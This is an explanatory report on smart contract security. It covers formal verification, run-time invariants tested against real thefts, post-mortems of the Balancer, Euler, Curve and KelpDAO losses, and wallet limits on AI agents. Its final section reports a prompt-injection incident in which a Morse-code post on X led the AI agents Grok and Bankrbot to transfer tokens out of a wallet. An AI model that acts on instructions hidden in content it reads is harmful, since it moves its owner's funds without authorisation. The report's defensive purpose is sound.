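Babel and colleagues modeled two versions of Uniswap, a similar exchange called SushiSwap, and the lending protocol MakerDAO in K, a framework for formally defining programming languages. They give K's prover a starting state, a set of pending transactions, and a claim that the extractable value is no more than some amount. The sizes of the validator's own trades can be left unspecified. The prover returns either a proof of the claim or a sequence of transactions that extracts more than that amount. The models leave out the conditions under which a real contract would revert, and some of these sequences would not work in practice, so the tool replays each one against real blockchain data, which takes about 39 milliseconds.

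The main difficulty is the number of possible orders. Nine transactions can be ordered in 362,880 ways, and ten in more than 3.6 million. The tool skips orders that must give the same result, such as those that differ only by swapping two trades in unrelated pools. It fully searches blocks with up to nine relevant transactions and tries 400,000 random orders for larger ones.

Babel and colleagues estimate from random samples of blocks that reordering trades on the three exchanges could have earned about $56 million a month in 2021, whether or not anyone took that profit. In one real case, a trader had made 76 ETH from price differences between two exchanges, and the researchers used their tool to find that 123 ETH had been available.

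The paper also shows how a new contract can make an existing one more dangerous. For example, a pool might hold 1,000 units of a token and 900 ETH, while a betting contract pays 100 ETH if the pool ever holds more ether than tokens. Trades keep the product of the reserves at 900,000, so the reserves become equal at about 949 each, and about 49 ETH of purchases is enough to win the bet. If the pending trades include 60 ETH of purchases and a similar value of sales, a mixed order might never reach that point. A validator who has placed the bet can put all the purchases first, claim the prize, and then let the sales through. Babel and colleagues say that contracts compose securely if adding the new one raises the extractable value by no more than a chosen fraction ε.

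Their bounds are narrower than the invariants in the previous section. A bound applies to one starting state, one set of pending transactions, and the kinds of added transactions that the tool's user has specified. It does not show that the contracts will remain safe in every later state.

### Two hard cases

The appendix to *Solvent* includes a contract that only its owner can freeze. After that, all withdrawals revert, and no function can undo the freeze. A bank built this way would always be solvent, because no money could leave after the freeze. Conservation and authorization would also hold. An engineer could also prove that only the owner can freeze the bank, but that would not protect customers from the owner. The bank violates the strategic property of withdrawal, because customers of a frozen bank cannot make any call that pays them.

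Bartoletti and colleagues show how easily a specification can miss this. They wrote two rules for Certora's prover. One requires only that some withdrawal succeed in some state, and it passes because withdrawals work before the freeze. The other requires every withdrawal to succeed, and it fails even for an honest bank because a customer might ask for more than the bank holds. An engineer could make the second rule pass by assuming that the bank has enough money and is not frozen, but the rule would then no longer cover the frozen state, which is the one that harms customers.

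A time lock would make the freeze switch less dangerous. The property to prove would be that every customer can still withdraw after a freeze is announced and before it takes effect. Upgrades need the same notice and chance to withdraw, because a proof about the old code does not cover the new code.

The other hard case is an exchange that meets every minimum output but orders trades in a way that loses its users money. The pool again holds 10 ETH and 20,000 USDC and charges no fees. A user offers 1,000 USDC, which would buy 0.476 ETH if there were no other trades, and sets a minimum of 0.43 ETH. The exchange's operator first buys 0.476 ETH for 1,000 USDC, which raises the price. The user's trade then pays 0.433 ETH, just above the minimum, and the operator sells the 0.476 ETH back for 1,095 USDC. The operator makes 95 USDC, and the user receives 9% less ETH than they would have without the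 operator's trades.

This is called a sandwich attack, and it breaks none of the safety properties in the table. The product of the reserves never falls, everyone signed their own trades, and the user received more than the minimum. The attack does break the relational property that the user should receive at least as much as they would have without the operator's trades. A minimum of 0.476 ETH would have blocked the attack, but it would also have made the trade revert after even a slight ordinary price rise. An exchange can be designed so that the order of trades has no effect, for example by settling all trades in a block at one price.

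### Suitability and best interest

A promise to act in the user's best interest can be partly written as a formula. An engineer could require that a trade get a price at least as good as the best one on three named exchanges at that moment. This safety property is useful, but it doesn't cover whether a fourth exchange has a better price, whether the price will be better in an hour, or whether the user should be buying ether at all. Users' interests can also conflict, as those of depositors and borrowers do in a liquidation, so somebody has to decide whose interests come first before anyone can write the formula.

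Ciliberto and colleagues accept that formulas can't settle every term of an agreement, such as whether a hotel is right for a particular family. In their travel contract, the family and the agency agree on an AI model and a fixed prompt that will rate hotels from photos and reviews. The contract requires every booked hotel to have a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. The agent can prove that a hotel's rating meets this condition, but the proof doesn't show that the rating is a good guide to what the family would like.

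## How many real attacks would run-time invariants have stopped?

A run-time check, usually a `require` statement, can protect users even if nobody has proved that the rest of the contract is correct. It can also stop an attack nobody foresaw, as long as the attack breaks the condition being checked.

### Replaying 28 attacks

Bobadilla, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *Smart Contract Invariants Protect Against Cybercriminals*, tested whether invariants would have stopped real thefts. They started from DeFiHackLabs, a public collection of 871 attacks on contracts, each with a program that reproduces it. Of these, 359 took place on Ethereum between July 2017 and June 2026. For each attack they studied, two researchers separately wrote an invariant that would have stopped it, and a third settled disagreements. They had eight hours per attack and could read the victim's code, published accounts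 of the attack, and the reproduction program. They ended up with 28 attacks, each paired with an invariant that stops it.

The largest loss came from BeautyChain (BEC), a token with a `batchTransfer` function that sends the same amount to several people. In April 2018, an attacker who had no tokens used it to send 2²⁵⁵ tokens to each of two accounts. The function calculated the total as 2 × 2²⁵⁵ = 2²⁵⁶, which is one more than the largest number the machine can store, so the total wrapped around to 0. The attacker's empty balance was enough to cover that total, and each account received 2²⁵⁵ tokens. The researchers' invariant limits the amount per person to the largest storable number divided by the number of recipients. For two recipients, the limit is 2²⁵⁵ − 1, so the attack exceeds it by one and the transaction reverts.

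Bobadilla and colleagues sorted the 28 invariants into eight families.

| Family | Attacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prices and oracles | 8 | A trade must return at least 99.5% of the amount put in |
| Ledger and supply | 6 | New tokens can't take the supply above a cap |
| Access control | 4 | Only an account's owner can destroy its tokens |
| Calls to other contracts | 4 | Nobody can re-enter a function before it finishes |
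| Business logic | 2 | A user can't withdraw the same stake twice |
| Arithmetic | 2 | The BEC limit |
| Input validation | 1 | An address the caller supplies must not be a contract |
| Setup | 1 | Transfers can't run until someone has set the exchange pool's address |

To test the invariants, the researchers built a tool that replays past transactions. It copies Ethereum's state from the block before a transaction, replaces the contract's code, and runs any earlier transactions in the same block, then the transaction itself. A trace of each run records whether the transaction succeeded, which internal calls it made, and what it stored. The tool first compares the original trace from the blockchain with the trace from a replay that uses the contract's unmodified source code, recompiled. If these differ, the replay is unreliable and the result counts as inconclusive. If they match, the tool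 compares the recompiled version with a version that includes the invariant, and any difference must come from the invariant.

All 28 invariants stopped both the reproduced attack and the original attack transaction. The researchers then replayed 108,637 earlier transactions that had used the protected functions. The invariants left 106,815 (98.3%) unchanged and altered 1,526. The other 296 were inconclusive, mostly because a call had originally run out of gas but succeeded in the replay, which supplies extra gas. Because of that extra gas, the study also can't show how many transactions the added check would have caused to run out of gas.

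### What the results leave out

The score is perfect because of how the researchers selected the cases, as they acknowledge in their paper. They failed to write an invariant for 25 other attacks, which they attribute to the time limit and their limited knowledge of the protocols. With those attacks included, the invariants stopped 28 of 53, or 53%.

They also knew how each attack worked when they wrote the invariant, and many of the invariants simply repair the bug. If BEC's programmers had thought of the limit on `batchTransfer`, they would probably have written the multiplication safely. A short check would have been enough in these 28 cases, but the study doesn't show that a developer would have thought of it beforehand.

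The stolen sums are also very uneven. About $1.04 billion of the $1.07 billion total comes from BEC and another token, SmartMesh, which both had overflow bugs in April 2018. Solidity now checks for overflow by default. The other 26 attacks took roughly $34 million in total, and more than half of the 28 took less than $100,000 each. Some of the largest recent losses involve no contract bug. For example, OpenZeppelin's *Lessons from KelpDAO Hack* traces the $292 million that KelpDAO lost in April 2026 to a configuration choice.

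The 98.3% figure depends heavily on two busy tokens, BEC and grok, which supply about 94% of the unchanged transactions. Without them, the invariants left 6,282 of 7,838 transactions unchanged, or about 80%. Six of the 28 contracts had no earlier transactions to replay. In six of the remaining 22, the invariant changed more than half of the transactions.

Some of the 1,526 changes were desirable, because the invariants also blocked earlier thefts that used the same method. They blocked a rescue too, in which a friendly hacker had moved money out of the protocol Anyswap before a thief could take it. But the researchers classified 969 of the changed transactions as honest uses that conflicted with an invariant that was too strict or had too tight a numerical limit. Of these, 45 still went through but stored different values. A single check that only Uniswap's router contract can pass, in a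 token called QTN, accounts for 782 of the 969.

Another 466 changes came from Nimbus, an exchange. Most were ordinary trades that broke the rule protecting the product of the pool's reserves, which the vulnerable contract did not enforce properly. The researchers classify these trades as misuse but say the traders were not attackers. Blocking the trades protects the pool's depositors.

### Two invariants that blocked honest users

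Yearn invests its users' deposits. In February 2021, an attacker took about $11 million by forcing one of its vaults to invest at a bad price. The attack used the `earn` function, which accounts other than Yearn's governance account could call. The researchers' invariant restricts the function to the governance account, which stops the attack but also blocks 88 of the 93 earlier calls. All 88 came from a keeper, an automated account that does routine work for the vault on a schedule. The invariant needs to allow the keeper too, and somebody would have to update it whenever the keeper's address changed.

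Inverse Finance, a lending protocol, lost $1.26 million in June 2022. The attacker used a flash loan, which lets someone borrow a very large sum for one transaction, to push up the price of a share in an exchange pool. The researchers added an invariant to the function that reports this price. The function then reverts if the price differs by more than 10% from a reference value from Curve, the exchange that runs the pool.

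The limit blocks the attacker's price spike, but it also blocks 41 of 49 earlier price readings, which were legitimate and occurred during ordinary price swings. Bobadilla and colleagues suggest a wider limit that adjusts to volatility. That would let more legitimate readings through but would also give an attacker more room to distort the price when the market is already moving.

### Learning rules from a contract's history

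In *Demystifying Invariant Effectiveness for Securing Smart Contracts*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested invariants against 27 real attacks, using rules derived from transactions that took place before each attack. The attacks were larger thefts, each of more than $300,000, on Ethereum between February 2020 and August 2022. Bobadilla and colleagues describe their own study as the first to measure how well invariants protect against real attacks, but Chen and colleagues had already done so.

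The tool Trace2Inv has 23 templates for rules, such as an upper limit on the amount a function handles. It sets the limit from the first 70% of a contract's transactions. The rule is then tested on the remaining 30% to see how often it blocks honest users, and on the attack to see whether it works.

The attack on Harvest Finance in October 2020 shows why run-time invariants can succeed. The attacker distorted a price with borrowed money, deposited 49.98 million USDC in a Harvest vault, received too many shares, and redeemed them for 50.30 million USDC. The attacker did this three times in one transaction. No earlier transaction had withdrawn as much or used as much gas, and none had called the vault's withdrawal function from another contract. A rule against calls from contracts would have stopped the attack without affecting any earlier user.

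| Rule | Attacks stopped, of 27 | Honest transactions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No calls from other contracts | 15 | 0.2% |
| Upper limit on amounts handled | 18 | 1.6% |
| Limit on gas supplied with a call | 18 | 2.4% |
| Cap on total supply | 7 | 7.9% |
| Permitted range for oracle prices | 5 | 22.3% |
| No contract callers, plus limits on gas used and amounts | 23 | 3.99% |
| No contract callers, plus a block only if a transaction breaks both a time lock and the amount limit | 20 | 0.28% |

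The caps on supply and price did badly because those numbers change in normal use. A growing vault eventually passes any fixed cap, and then every deposit fails. In the last two rows, the broader combination stops three more attacks than the other but blocks about 14 times as many honest transactions. The researchers chose both combinations because they did best on these 27 attacks, so both would probably do worse on new ones.

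An attacker can also read a contract's rules and plan around them. Chen and colleagues checked by hand whether each blocked attacker could have done so. The limit on gas supplied with a call stopped 18 attacks, but in 17 of them the attacker could have kept similar profits by sending a different amount of gas. Attackers could also have kept similar profits in 6 of the 18 attacks stopped by the limit on amounts. None of the 15 attackers blocked by the rule against contract callers could have got around it.

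Honest users can often get past a limit on amounts by splitting a large transaction into smaller ones, but they can't easily get around the rule against contract callers, which blocks other protocols and anyone whose wallet is a contract.

These rules cost little to run. In four contracts that the researchers tested, the two combinations increased gas use by at most 0.68%, assuming the contracts use a cheaper kind of temporary storage that Ethereum introduced in March 2024. Without that storage, the increase reached 4.09% in one contract.

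### Tools that generate invariants

Bobadilla and colleagues tried to find their 28 invariants automatically, using the three existing tools they could get to run. InvCon and InvCon+, which learn from past transactions, found none. FLAMES, a language model trained on conditions from deployed contracts, found two. One of the two, the 10% limit for Inverse Finance, blocks most legitimate price readings.

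The test counted only matches with the handwritten invariant, so it may have missed other conditions that would also have stopped the attack. Chen and colleagues had tested InvCon+ directly against their 27 attacks, and it stopped 3. It generated an average of 2,054 invariants per contract, and applying them all would have blocked 73.55% of honest transactions. None of these tools uses the general-purpose AI models of late 2026, which might do better.

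### Rules enforced by block builders

Developers can't add a check to a contract whose code is permanent, but the computers that assemble blocks can enforce a rule from outside the contract. Linea, a network that runs alongside Ethereum, has activated a system that does this, called the Credible Layer. Applications can choose to use it, and four have, including the lending protocol Euler.

Linea's *Write and deploy assertions* describes how a developer writes a rule, called an assertion, in Solidity and registers it for a contract. The network begins to enforce the assertion after a waiting period. It simulates each transaction before adding it to a block, compares the state before and after, and drops the transaction if it breaks an assertion. Assertions run outside the blockchain, so they can include calculations that would be too expensive in a contract, such as checking the sum of every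 user's balance against the total supply.

*Credible Blocks*, an earlier proposal for the same system, reports that checking 900 assertions against 1,900 transactions added about 50 milliseconds to block-building time. In that design, a block builder who includes a transaction that breaks an assertion pays a financial penalty.

Linea argues that the system requires no new trust, because users already trust the network to include their transactions. But unlike a check inside a contract, which works no matter who builds the block, an assertion protects users only as long as the block builder enforces it.

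The tutorial also contains an overly strict rule. It is described as preventing unauthorized changes to a contract's owner, but the code rejects every change of owner. In the test meant to confirm that the rule works, the real owner tries to transfer the contract and the attempt times out. The rule would stop a thief who had stolen the owner's key, but it also prevents the owner from handing over the contract unless someone removes the rule.

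The XRP Ledger applies this kind of protection to all its users. XRP Ledger's *Invariant Checking* describes how separate code checks the result of each transaction before it becomes final and rejects any transaction that breaks the ledger's strict rules.

### The proposal to make specifications binding

In a16z's *Big Ideas 2026* (2025), the security researcher Daejun Park proposes replacing "code is law", the idea that anything the code permits is legitimate, with "spec is law". Developers would write down a protocol's main safety properties, try to prove them before deployment, and make every transaction satisfy them at run time. Park writes that almost every exploit so far would have tripped one of these checks, but he doesn't give a count. The 25 failures in the study by Bobadilla and colleagues suggest that finding a suitable check can be difficult even after an attack.

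Park works for a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in crypto companies. According to a16z's *Investing in Forta*, the firm led a funding round for Forta, which works on run-time security, so a16z stands to gain if more protocols adopt such checks.

Exchange pools suit the proposal because developers can state a pool's main safety properties without knowing how an attack will work. a16z crypto's *Runtime enforcement* recommends checking two such properties. A pool's total liquidity should fall only when depositors withdraw, and the value of each depositor's share should never fall. The paper says every major exploit of this kind of exchange broke at least one of them. In the Balancer attack, the attackers temporarily shrank the pools until tiny rounding errors mattered. In a pool with only 10 units of a token, an error of one unit is 10% of the reserve. A check on the value of a share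 can catch the resulting loss without identifying the rounding error.

Other security specialists are more cautious. In DL News' *A16z Crypto wants DeFi to ditch ‘code is law’*, Gonçalo Magalhães of Immunefi says extra checks raise gas costs, which could drive users to cheaper protocols. He also says the checks can't cover every exploit that developers fail to anticipate. Felix Wilhelm of Asymmetric Research says that for many real hacks, it is difficult or impossible to write an invariant that detects the attack but never triggers in normal use. He says protocols more often use run-time checks to spot anomalies, such as an unusual outflow of money, and that these checks may limit a theft without preventing it.

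A check that halts activity in this way is often called a circuit breaker. Suppose a vault stops all withdrawals once 5% of its money has left within an hour. A thief can take at most 5% before withdrawals stop. But if bad news makes many honest depositors withdraw at once, those who try after the first 5% of the money has left can't get theirs out.

### When a limit is too loose or too tight

A theft can satisfy a rule that is too loose. In August 2026, attackers exploited two bugs in software shared by six blockchains. BlockSec reports that they combined the bugs in a transaction that left the total supply unchanged, so a rule about total supply alone would not have stopped them. A rule can also have the same flaw as the code it guards. In the BEC attack, a check that summed the balance changes with the same wrapping arithmetic would have passed, because the two credits of 2²⁵⁵ sum to 2²⁵⁶,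 which wraps around to 0.

A rule that is too tight can harm honest users more than a failed transaction would. The lending protocol Aave caps the price it will accept for wstETH, a token that represents staked ether. Live Bitcoin News' *Aave Fixes stETH Oracle Bug That Triggered $700K in Liquidations* explains that the cap guards against attackers who inflate the price. On March 10, 2026, an automated update set the cap incorrectly, and Aave used a price that was about 2.85% too low.

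The cap doesn't make transactions revert, so Aave kept using the wrong price. A borrower with a health factor of 1.02 would have dropped to about 0.99, low enough for liquidation. LlamaRisk's *Post-Mortem* puts the resulting liquidations at roughly $26.6 million. They affected 34 accounts, according to The Block's *Aave suffers oracle glitch, triggering $26 million in unfair wstETH liquidations* (2026), and the owners were promised compensation.

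a16z crypto advises developers to make limits no tighter than necessary and to consider a switch that lets an administrator relax a rule if it traps users' money. But an attacker who stole the administrator's key could use the switch to turn off the protection. A time lock on the switch would give users warning, but users whose money was already trapped would have to wait for the delay to end before withdrawing it.

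## Why have verified and audited protocols still lost users' money?

Four security firms had audited the exchange Balancer's code for flaws before attackers drained its pools in November 2025. One firm, Certora, had also proved properties of the pools that lost the money. The attack didn't break those properties, because none of them covered how much a trader has to pay.

### What Certora had proved about Balancer

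Each Balancer pool issues its own token, which represents a share of the pool's assets. Certora worked on one family of these, the stable pools, from June to September 2022. Certora's *Stable Pool* (2022) states that the prover showed the contracts to be correct "with respect to the formal rules" that Balancer and Certora had written. Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025) lists the two main results:

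- The users' balances of pool shares never add up to more than the total supply.
- Nobody can create new shares without a corresponding increase in the pool's assets.

These are forms of the conservation and solvency conditions, and neither limits the price of a swap.

### How the attackers emptied the pools

Stable pools trade tokens that should keep a steady exchange rate, such as ether and a token that represents staked ether. To compare two tokens, the contract multiplies each amount by the token's exchange rate. When a trader asked for an exact amount of a token, the contract rounded the result down. It should have rounded up, because the result determines what the trader pays.

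Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), who work for OpenZeppelin, describe an attack transaction in which the attackers asked for 17 units of a token with a rate of about 1.058. The contract should have charged for 17.99 units but dropped the fraction and charged for 17, which is 5.5% too little. A unit is a billionth of a billionth of a token, and the error is always less than one unit, so nobody would notice it in an ordinary trade.

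The attackers therefore needed a nearly empty pool, and two features of Balancer let them create one. Its `batchSwap` function lets a trader make many swaps in one transaction and settle only the net amounts at the end. The pools also accepted their own shares as a token to trade, so the attackers could sell shares they did not own, take out nearly all the other tokens, and owe the shares until the end of the transaction.

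To see why this was so profitable, consider a simplified pool with 1,000 shares and 1,000 tokens, where a share always costs the number of tokens divided by the number of shares in circulation.

1. The attackers sell 990 borrowed shares for 990 tokens, which leaves 10 shares and 10 tokens.
2. They make many underpaid swaps and gain 5 of the remaining tokens. A share now costs half a token.
3. They buy back the 990 shares they owe for 495 tokens.

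The attackers have gained 990 + 5 − 495 = 500 tokens. The rounding error gave them only 5 tokens directly, but it also halved the price of the shares they had to buy back.

Both of Certora's properties hold throughout this example. The balances never exceed the supply, and the attackers pay tokens for every share they buy. The depositors still have all their shares at the end, but each share is worth half as much.

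BlockSec's *In-Depth Analysis* (2025) reconstructs a transaction in which the attackers repeated a cycle of three swaps 25 times. The first swap left the pool with a tiny balance of the chosen token, the second exploited the rounding, and the third traded back so the cycle could start again. The attackers collected the profit in a separate transaction, probably to avoid detection. Balancer could not pause the affected pools, and copycat attacks followed.

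Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) reports that the hack took more than $100 million across nine networks. BlockSec counts more than $125 million, including losses at projects that had copied Balancer's code. The Block's *Balancer plans to distribute $8 million in recovered funds* reports that rescuers saved about $28 million.

### Two properties that would have caught the error

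Certora later named two properties that would have exposed the flaw. One is that a trader who swaps one token for another and then swaps back should never end up with more than they started with. The other, which a16z crypto also recommends, is that no user operation should lower the value of a pool share.

The earlier pool of 100 A and 100 B shows how the round-trip property works. Suppose its contract wrongly rounds payments down. A trader asks for 9 B and pays 9 A, although the exact price is 9.89 A. The pool now holds 109 A and 91 B. The trader then asks for 10 A and pays 9 B, although the exact price is 9.19 B. The trader now has one more A than at the start and the same amount of B. If the contract had rounded payments up, the trader would have paid 10 A and then 10 B, and lost one B on the round trip.

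The engineer has to check every way of trading back. If the trader offers the 9 B and lets the contract calculate the payout, the exact payout is 9.81 A, which the contract correctly rounds down to 9. The trader gains nothing, so a test that covers only this case would miss the bug.

The share-value property catches the bug at the first swap. The product of the reserves falls from 10,000 to 9,919 while the number of shares stays the same, so each share represents less. The property covers only what users do, so a fall in the tokens' market price doesn't break it.

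Balancer's third version, which Trail of Bits confirmed did not have this flaw, specifies a rounding direction for every calculation. Certora tried to verify those calculations, but the Vault, the contract that holds the pools' tokens, was too complex for its prover. Instead, it proved a round-trip rule, `swappingBackAndForth`, on a simplified pool and added tests where it could not complete a proof. The proof covered all possible values in that pool, including tiny balances. Certora acknowledges that the rule doesn't exclude every exploit.

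Certora also notes that replacing the stable pools' mathematics with simpler functions can hide small rounding errors that build up, so even if engineers had written the round-trip rule in 2022, a prover might have accepted it.

### Euler: one function without the check

Euler, a lending protocol, lost about $197 million in March 2023. DeFiSafety, which rates protocols, records that Certora had formally verified Euler and lists a Certora audit from October 2021. The attackers used a function that Euler's developers added after that audit, in a 2022 upgrade.

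The new function, `donateToReserves`, let users give some of their collateral to the protocol's reserves. Jon Stephens, who runs the audit firm Veridise, explains that Euler's other functions for moving users' funds ended by checking that the user's collateral still covered the debt, but this one did not. A user could therefore make their own account unhealthy by donating, and Euler offered a discount of up to 20% to anyone who liquidated an unhealthy account.

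Suppose an attacker's account has collateral worth 100 and a debt of 93, so it is worth 7. The attacker donates 25 of the collateral to the protocol's reserves, leaving 75. The attacker's second account then liquidates the first at a 20% discount, taking the 75 of collateral and 60 of the debt. The second account is now worth 15, so the attacker has gained 8. The first account still owes 33, which nobody will repay, while the reserves have received only 25.

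Euler paid for a review of the upgrade, but the reviewers missed the flaw. Rekt's *Euler Finance* reports that the audit firm Sherlock took responsibility. According to CryptoPotato, the flawed function stayed in use for eight months despite a $1 million reward for reporting bugs.

Stephens recommends listing every function that can change a user's balance and confirming that each runs the health check. Veridise's software can do this automatically, and he says it flags only `donateToReserves` in the relevant Euler contract. He thinks it is much harder to tell whether anyone can profit from a missing check. In Euler's case, that depended on the rules for borrowing and liquidation, which were outside the new function. Veridise sells reviews that cover such interactions.

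### Curve: source code and compiled code

In July 2023, attackers took tens of millions of dollars from pools on the exchange Curve. The pools' source code, written in Vyper, was sound, but the compiler had translated it wrongly. Baek (2026), in *Verifying deployed bytecode against executable EVM semantics*, explains that the programmers had asked for one lock to cover every function that moved deposits, so that nobody could call one of these functions while another was running. But three versions of the Vyper compiler gave each function a separate lock.

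When an attacker withdrew deposits, the pool sent ether to the attacker's contract before it finished updating its records. The attacker's contract could then call the deposit function, which was still unlocked, and receive shares at a price based on the half-updated records.

Someone who verified the source code and assumed the compiler was correct would have concluded that the lock worked. Baek instead used the proof assistant Lean to examine the compiled bytecode. When he ran the faulty bytecode in a model of Ethereum's virtual machine, it allowed an attack of this kind. He also proved that the lock prevents the attack in bytecode from a corrected compiler.

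### KelpDAO: a contract that trusted one verifier

KelpDAO issues rsETH, a token that represents staked ether. Its bridge lets people use rsETH on several blockchains. A contract on Ethereum holds rsETH and releases it after receiving a message that someone has locked the same amount on another chain. Contracts on Ethereum can't read other chains, so this one relied on a verifier, a service outside the blockchain that checks such messages and signs the valid ones. LayerZero, the messaging system behind the bridge, lets each application choose its verifiers. KelpDAO's bridge required only one, which the company LayerZero Labs ran.

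On April 18, 2026, attackers made this contract release 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million. LayerZero Labs' *KelpDAO Incident Report* (2026) describes how they did it. In March, they tricked a LayerZero developer into downloading malicious code and used the developer's access to reach the company's servers. They altered two of the servers that supplied blockchain data to the verifier, so that the verifier received false data while the company's monitoring tools received correct answers. They then overloaded the outside servers that the verifier also used, so it fell back on the altered ones and signed a message about rsETH that nobody had locked.

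Runtime Verification's *KelpDAO Audit Passed. $292M Left Anyway* (2026) says the money sat behind "a single key", but LayerZero Labs found no evidence that anyone stole the signing keys. The signature was genuine but based on false data.

An engineer could have proved that the contract releases rsETH only after the required verifier signs a message. Users needed a stronger property, that the contract releases rsETH only if someone has locked the same amount elsewhere. The first property guarantees the second only if the verifier never signs a false message. If the contract required signatures from two verifiers, the second property would hold as long as at least one of them signed only true messages.

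The damage spread to people who had never used the bridge. According to OpenZeppelin, the attackers deposited 89,567 of the stolen rsETH in Aave as collateral and borrowed $190 million in ether against it. OpenZeppelin estimates that this left Aave with $123 million to $230 million of debt that nobody would repay. Borrowers had taken all the available ether from Aave's pools on five networks, so depositors could not withdraw theirs until someone repaid a loan or deposited more.

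The companies disagree about who was responsible for the setting. LayerZero Labs says the bridge's owner had reduced the number of verifiers from two to one. KelpDAO says LayerZero approved the configuration, according to the crypto news site The Defiant. OpenZeppelin says KelpDAO accepted the default of one verifier. About 47% of LayerZero applications had a similar arrangement, according to figures reported by ForkLog. LayerZero has since conceded that it should not have let its verifier act alone for high-value transactions, and the verifier no longer does so.

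Earlier that month, another protocol, Drift, lost $285 million after attackers spent several weeks deceiving people who held its keys, according to Runtime Verification. The keys controlled a multisig, an account that executes a transaction when enough key holders sign it, so checking the signatures could not have protected users from deceived signers.

### Five ways a guarantee can fail

| What went wrong | Case | What would have revealed it |
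|---|---|---|
| Nobody had written the property | Balancer | Rules about the value of swaps and shares, checked with nearly empty pools |
| The proof covered another version | Euler | A check of the whole protocol after each upgrade |
| The model differed from the code | Curve | A proof or test of the compiled bytecode |
| An assumption about the environment was false | KelpDAO | A list of outside services, with the worst result if each one gives false data |
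| Attackers gained control of someone's authority | Drift | An analysis of how much the key holders could take before users could respond |

A case can fit more than one row. The KelpDAO theft also began with a deceived employee. Balancer's developers introduced the conditions for the rounding attack after OpenZeppelin's first audit, so that audit covered an earlier version of the code.

The remedy in the last row differs from the others because a code review cannot show whether someone will later deceive a key holder. An engineer can still prove that the code limits what the keys can do, such as by enforcing a maximum withdrawal per day. Trail of Bits recommends such limits, along with time locks, because they reduce the loss even when nobody anticipated the attack.

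### Would a model of the whole system have helped?

Runtime Verification argues that KelpDAO could have found its weakness with a formal model of the whole bridge. To build one, the engineers would have had to list everyone the system trusts and work out what happens if each one fails. If the verifier failed, a single false message could release everything the contract held, then $1.07 billion. The model would also have included Aave, where a thief could quickly borrow against stolen rsETH. KelpDAO could then have weighed adding a second verifier against limiting large transfers.

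This is a good argument for writing assumptions down, but Runtime Verification sells such modelling, and its article ends by inviting protocols to get in touch. OpenZeppelin, which sells continuous reviews of protocols' settings, concludes instead that protocols need those reviews. KelpDAO could have found this problem without paying for either service, because LayerZero's own documentation recommended at least two verifiers.

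A model can also leave out an important assumption. If engineers modeled a bridge with two independent verifiers, they could prove that it survives the failure of either one. But if both verifiers actually read from the same servers, one attack could feed false data to both. LayerZero's single verifier already used several data sources, and the attackers defeated that precaution by altering some and overloading the others. Runtime Verification itself says that modeling doesn't guarantee safety.

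### Was the missing property easy to find?

Certora's two extra properties are short and don't mention any details of the attack, and the principle behind them was already familiar in 2022. When OpenZeppelin audited the first version of Balancer, it reported that rounding errors did not always favor the pool and recommended that they should. It rated the problem as low severity because an attacker's gain would normally be smaller than the transaction fees. But it also warned that, in extreme cases, attackers could exploit the errors repeatedly until a pool was empty.

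Balancer's programmers had noticed the issue too. In a comment beside the faulty rounding code in the second version, they wrote that the effect should be minimal, and that there would be no error unless the function that set the scaling factors was replaced. In July 2021 they began replacing that function in new kinds of pool with one that included exchange rates such as 1.058.

In October 2021, Trail of Bits reported the same rounding flaw in a different kind of Balancer pool, but could not tell whether anyone could exploit it there and marked its severity "undetermined". In September 2022, the firm reviewed the pools that attackers later drained, but the agreed scope excluded the mathematics library that contained the flaw.

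Reviewers therefore knew about the rounding error but not that attackers could use it to steal $100 million. Trail of Bits says that few in the industry considered rounding a serious risk in 2021, when the largest thefts involved stolen keys and faulty access controls. That changed after rounding attacks on Hundred Finance in 2023 and Sonne Finance in 2024, so by 2025 Balancer had good reason to revisit its old findings.

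*An Effective and Cost-Efficient Agentic Framework for Ethereum Smart Contract Auditing* (2026) reports that an AI system, Heimdallr, found the flaw in the pre-attack code. It flagged the rounding and used an SMT solver to show that repeated inputs of 8 or 9 units could cause large errors. But the researchers ran this test after the attack, and the system had guidance about rounding in division, so the result is weaker evidence that a reviewer in 2022 would have picked out this warning from all the others.

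Hindsight matters less in Euler's case, because its developers had already written down the missing property. In a document in Euler's code repository, they wrote that no action should leave an account with more debt than its collateral can support, after adjusting both for risk (anajuliabit, 2023, *Euler Finance Incident POC*). They had a program for testing invariants, but it did not test this one. anajuliabit wrote the missing test, and it fails when a user calls `donateToReserves`.

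## How can a wallet limit what an AI agent's transactions do?

In May 2026, a Morse code message on X tricked two AI agents, Grok and Bankrbot, into transferring 3 billion DRB tokens, worth between $150,000 and $200,000, out of a wallet on the Base network. According to the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), the theft depended on how the agents interpreted the message, not on a smart contract. A proof about the token's code would not have prevented it, because the code would have been right to carry out a transfer that the wallet had authorized. Limits in the wallet can prevent or reduce such a loss.

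### Keys with built-in limits

An ordinary Ethereum account carries out any transaction signed with its private key. Under *ERC-4337*, an Ethereum standard for accounts that are smart contracts, the account's code determines which requests it accepts. The agent submits a request, and a shared contract called the EntryPoint passes it to the account's `validateUserOp` function. This function checks the signature, and it can also apply any other rule the account's developer wrote and set a start and end time for the request. The EntryPoint has the account carry out the request only if the function accepts it.

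Such an account can give its owner a key that can do anything and give the agent a separate key that works only within limits. ZeroDev's *Permissions (Session Keys)* says that such keys, when short-lived, are commonly called session keys. The owner can restrict which contracts and functions the key may call, how much gas it may spend, how often it may act, and when. A request must satisfy all the restrictions. Alchemy's *Supported Permissions for Session Keys* gives the example of a key that works only from June 1 to June 15, can call only one staking contract, and can spend no more than 100 USDC.

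A list of allowed contracts is not enough to limit who an agent can pay. To send USDC, an agent calls the USDC contract and passes the recipient's address as an argument, so an agent that is allowed to call the contract can pay anyone. MetaMask's *Caveats reference*, which documents the limits available in the company's accounts, lists a condition that compares part of a call's data with a required value. The owner can use this condition to restrict payments to one recipient.

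The agent must also be unable to change its own limits. Alchemy's accounts can bar a key from calling the functions that upgrade the account or remove its modules. Ripple's *Policies best practices* warns that anyone with a certain permission can put a new policy into effect instantly unless the owner sets up approval groups.

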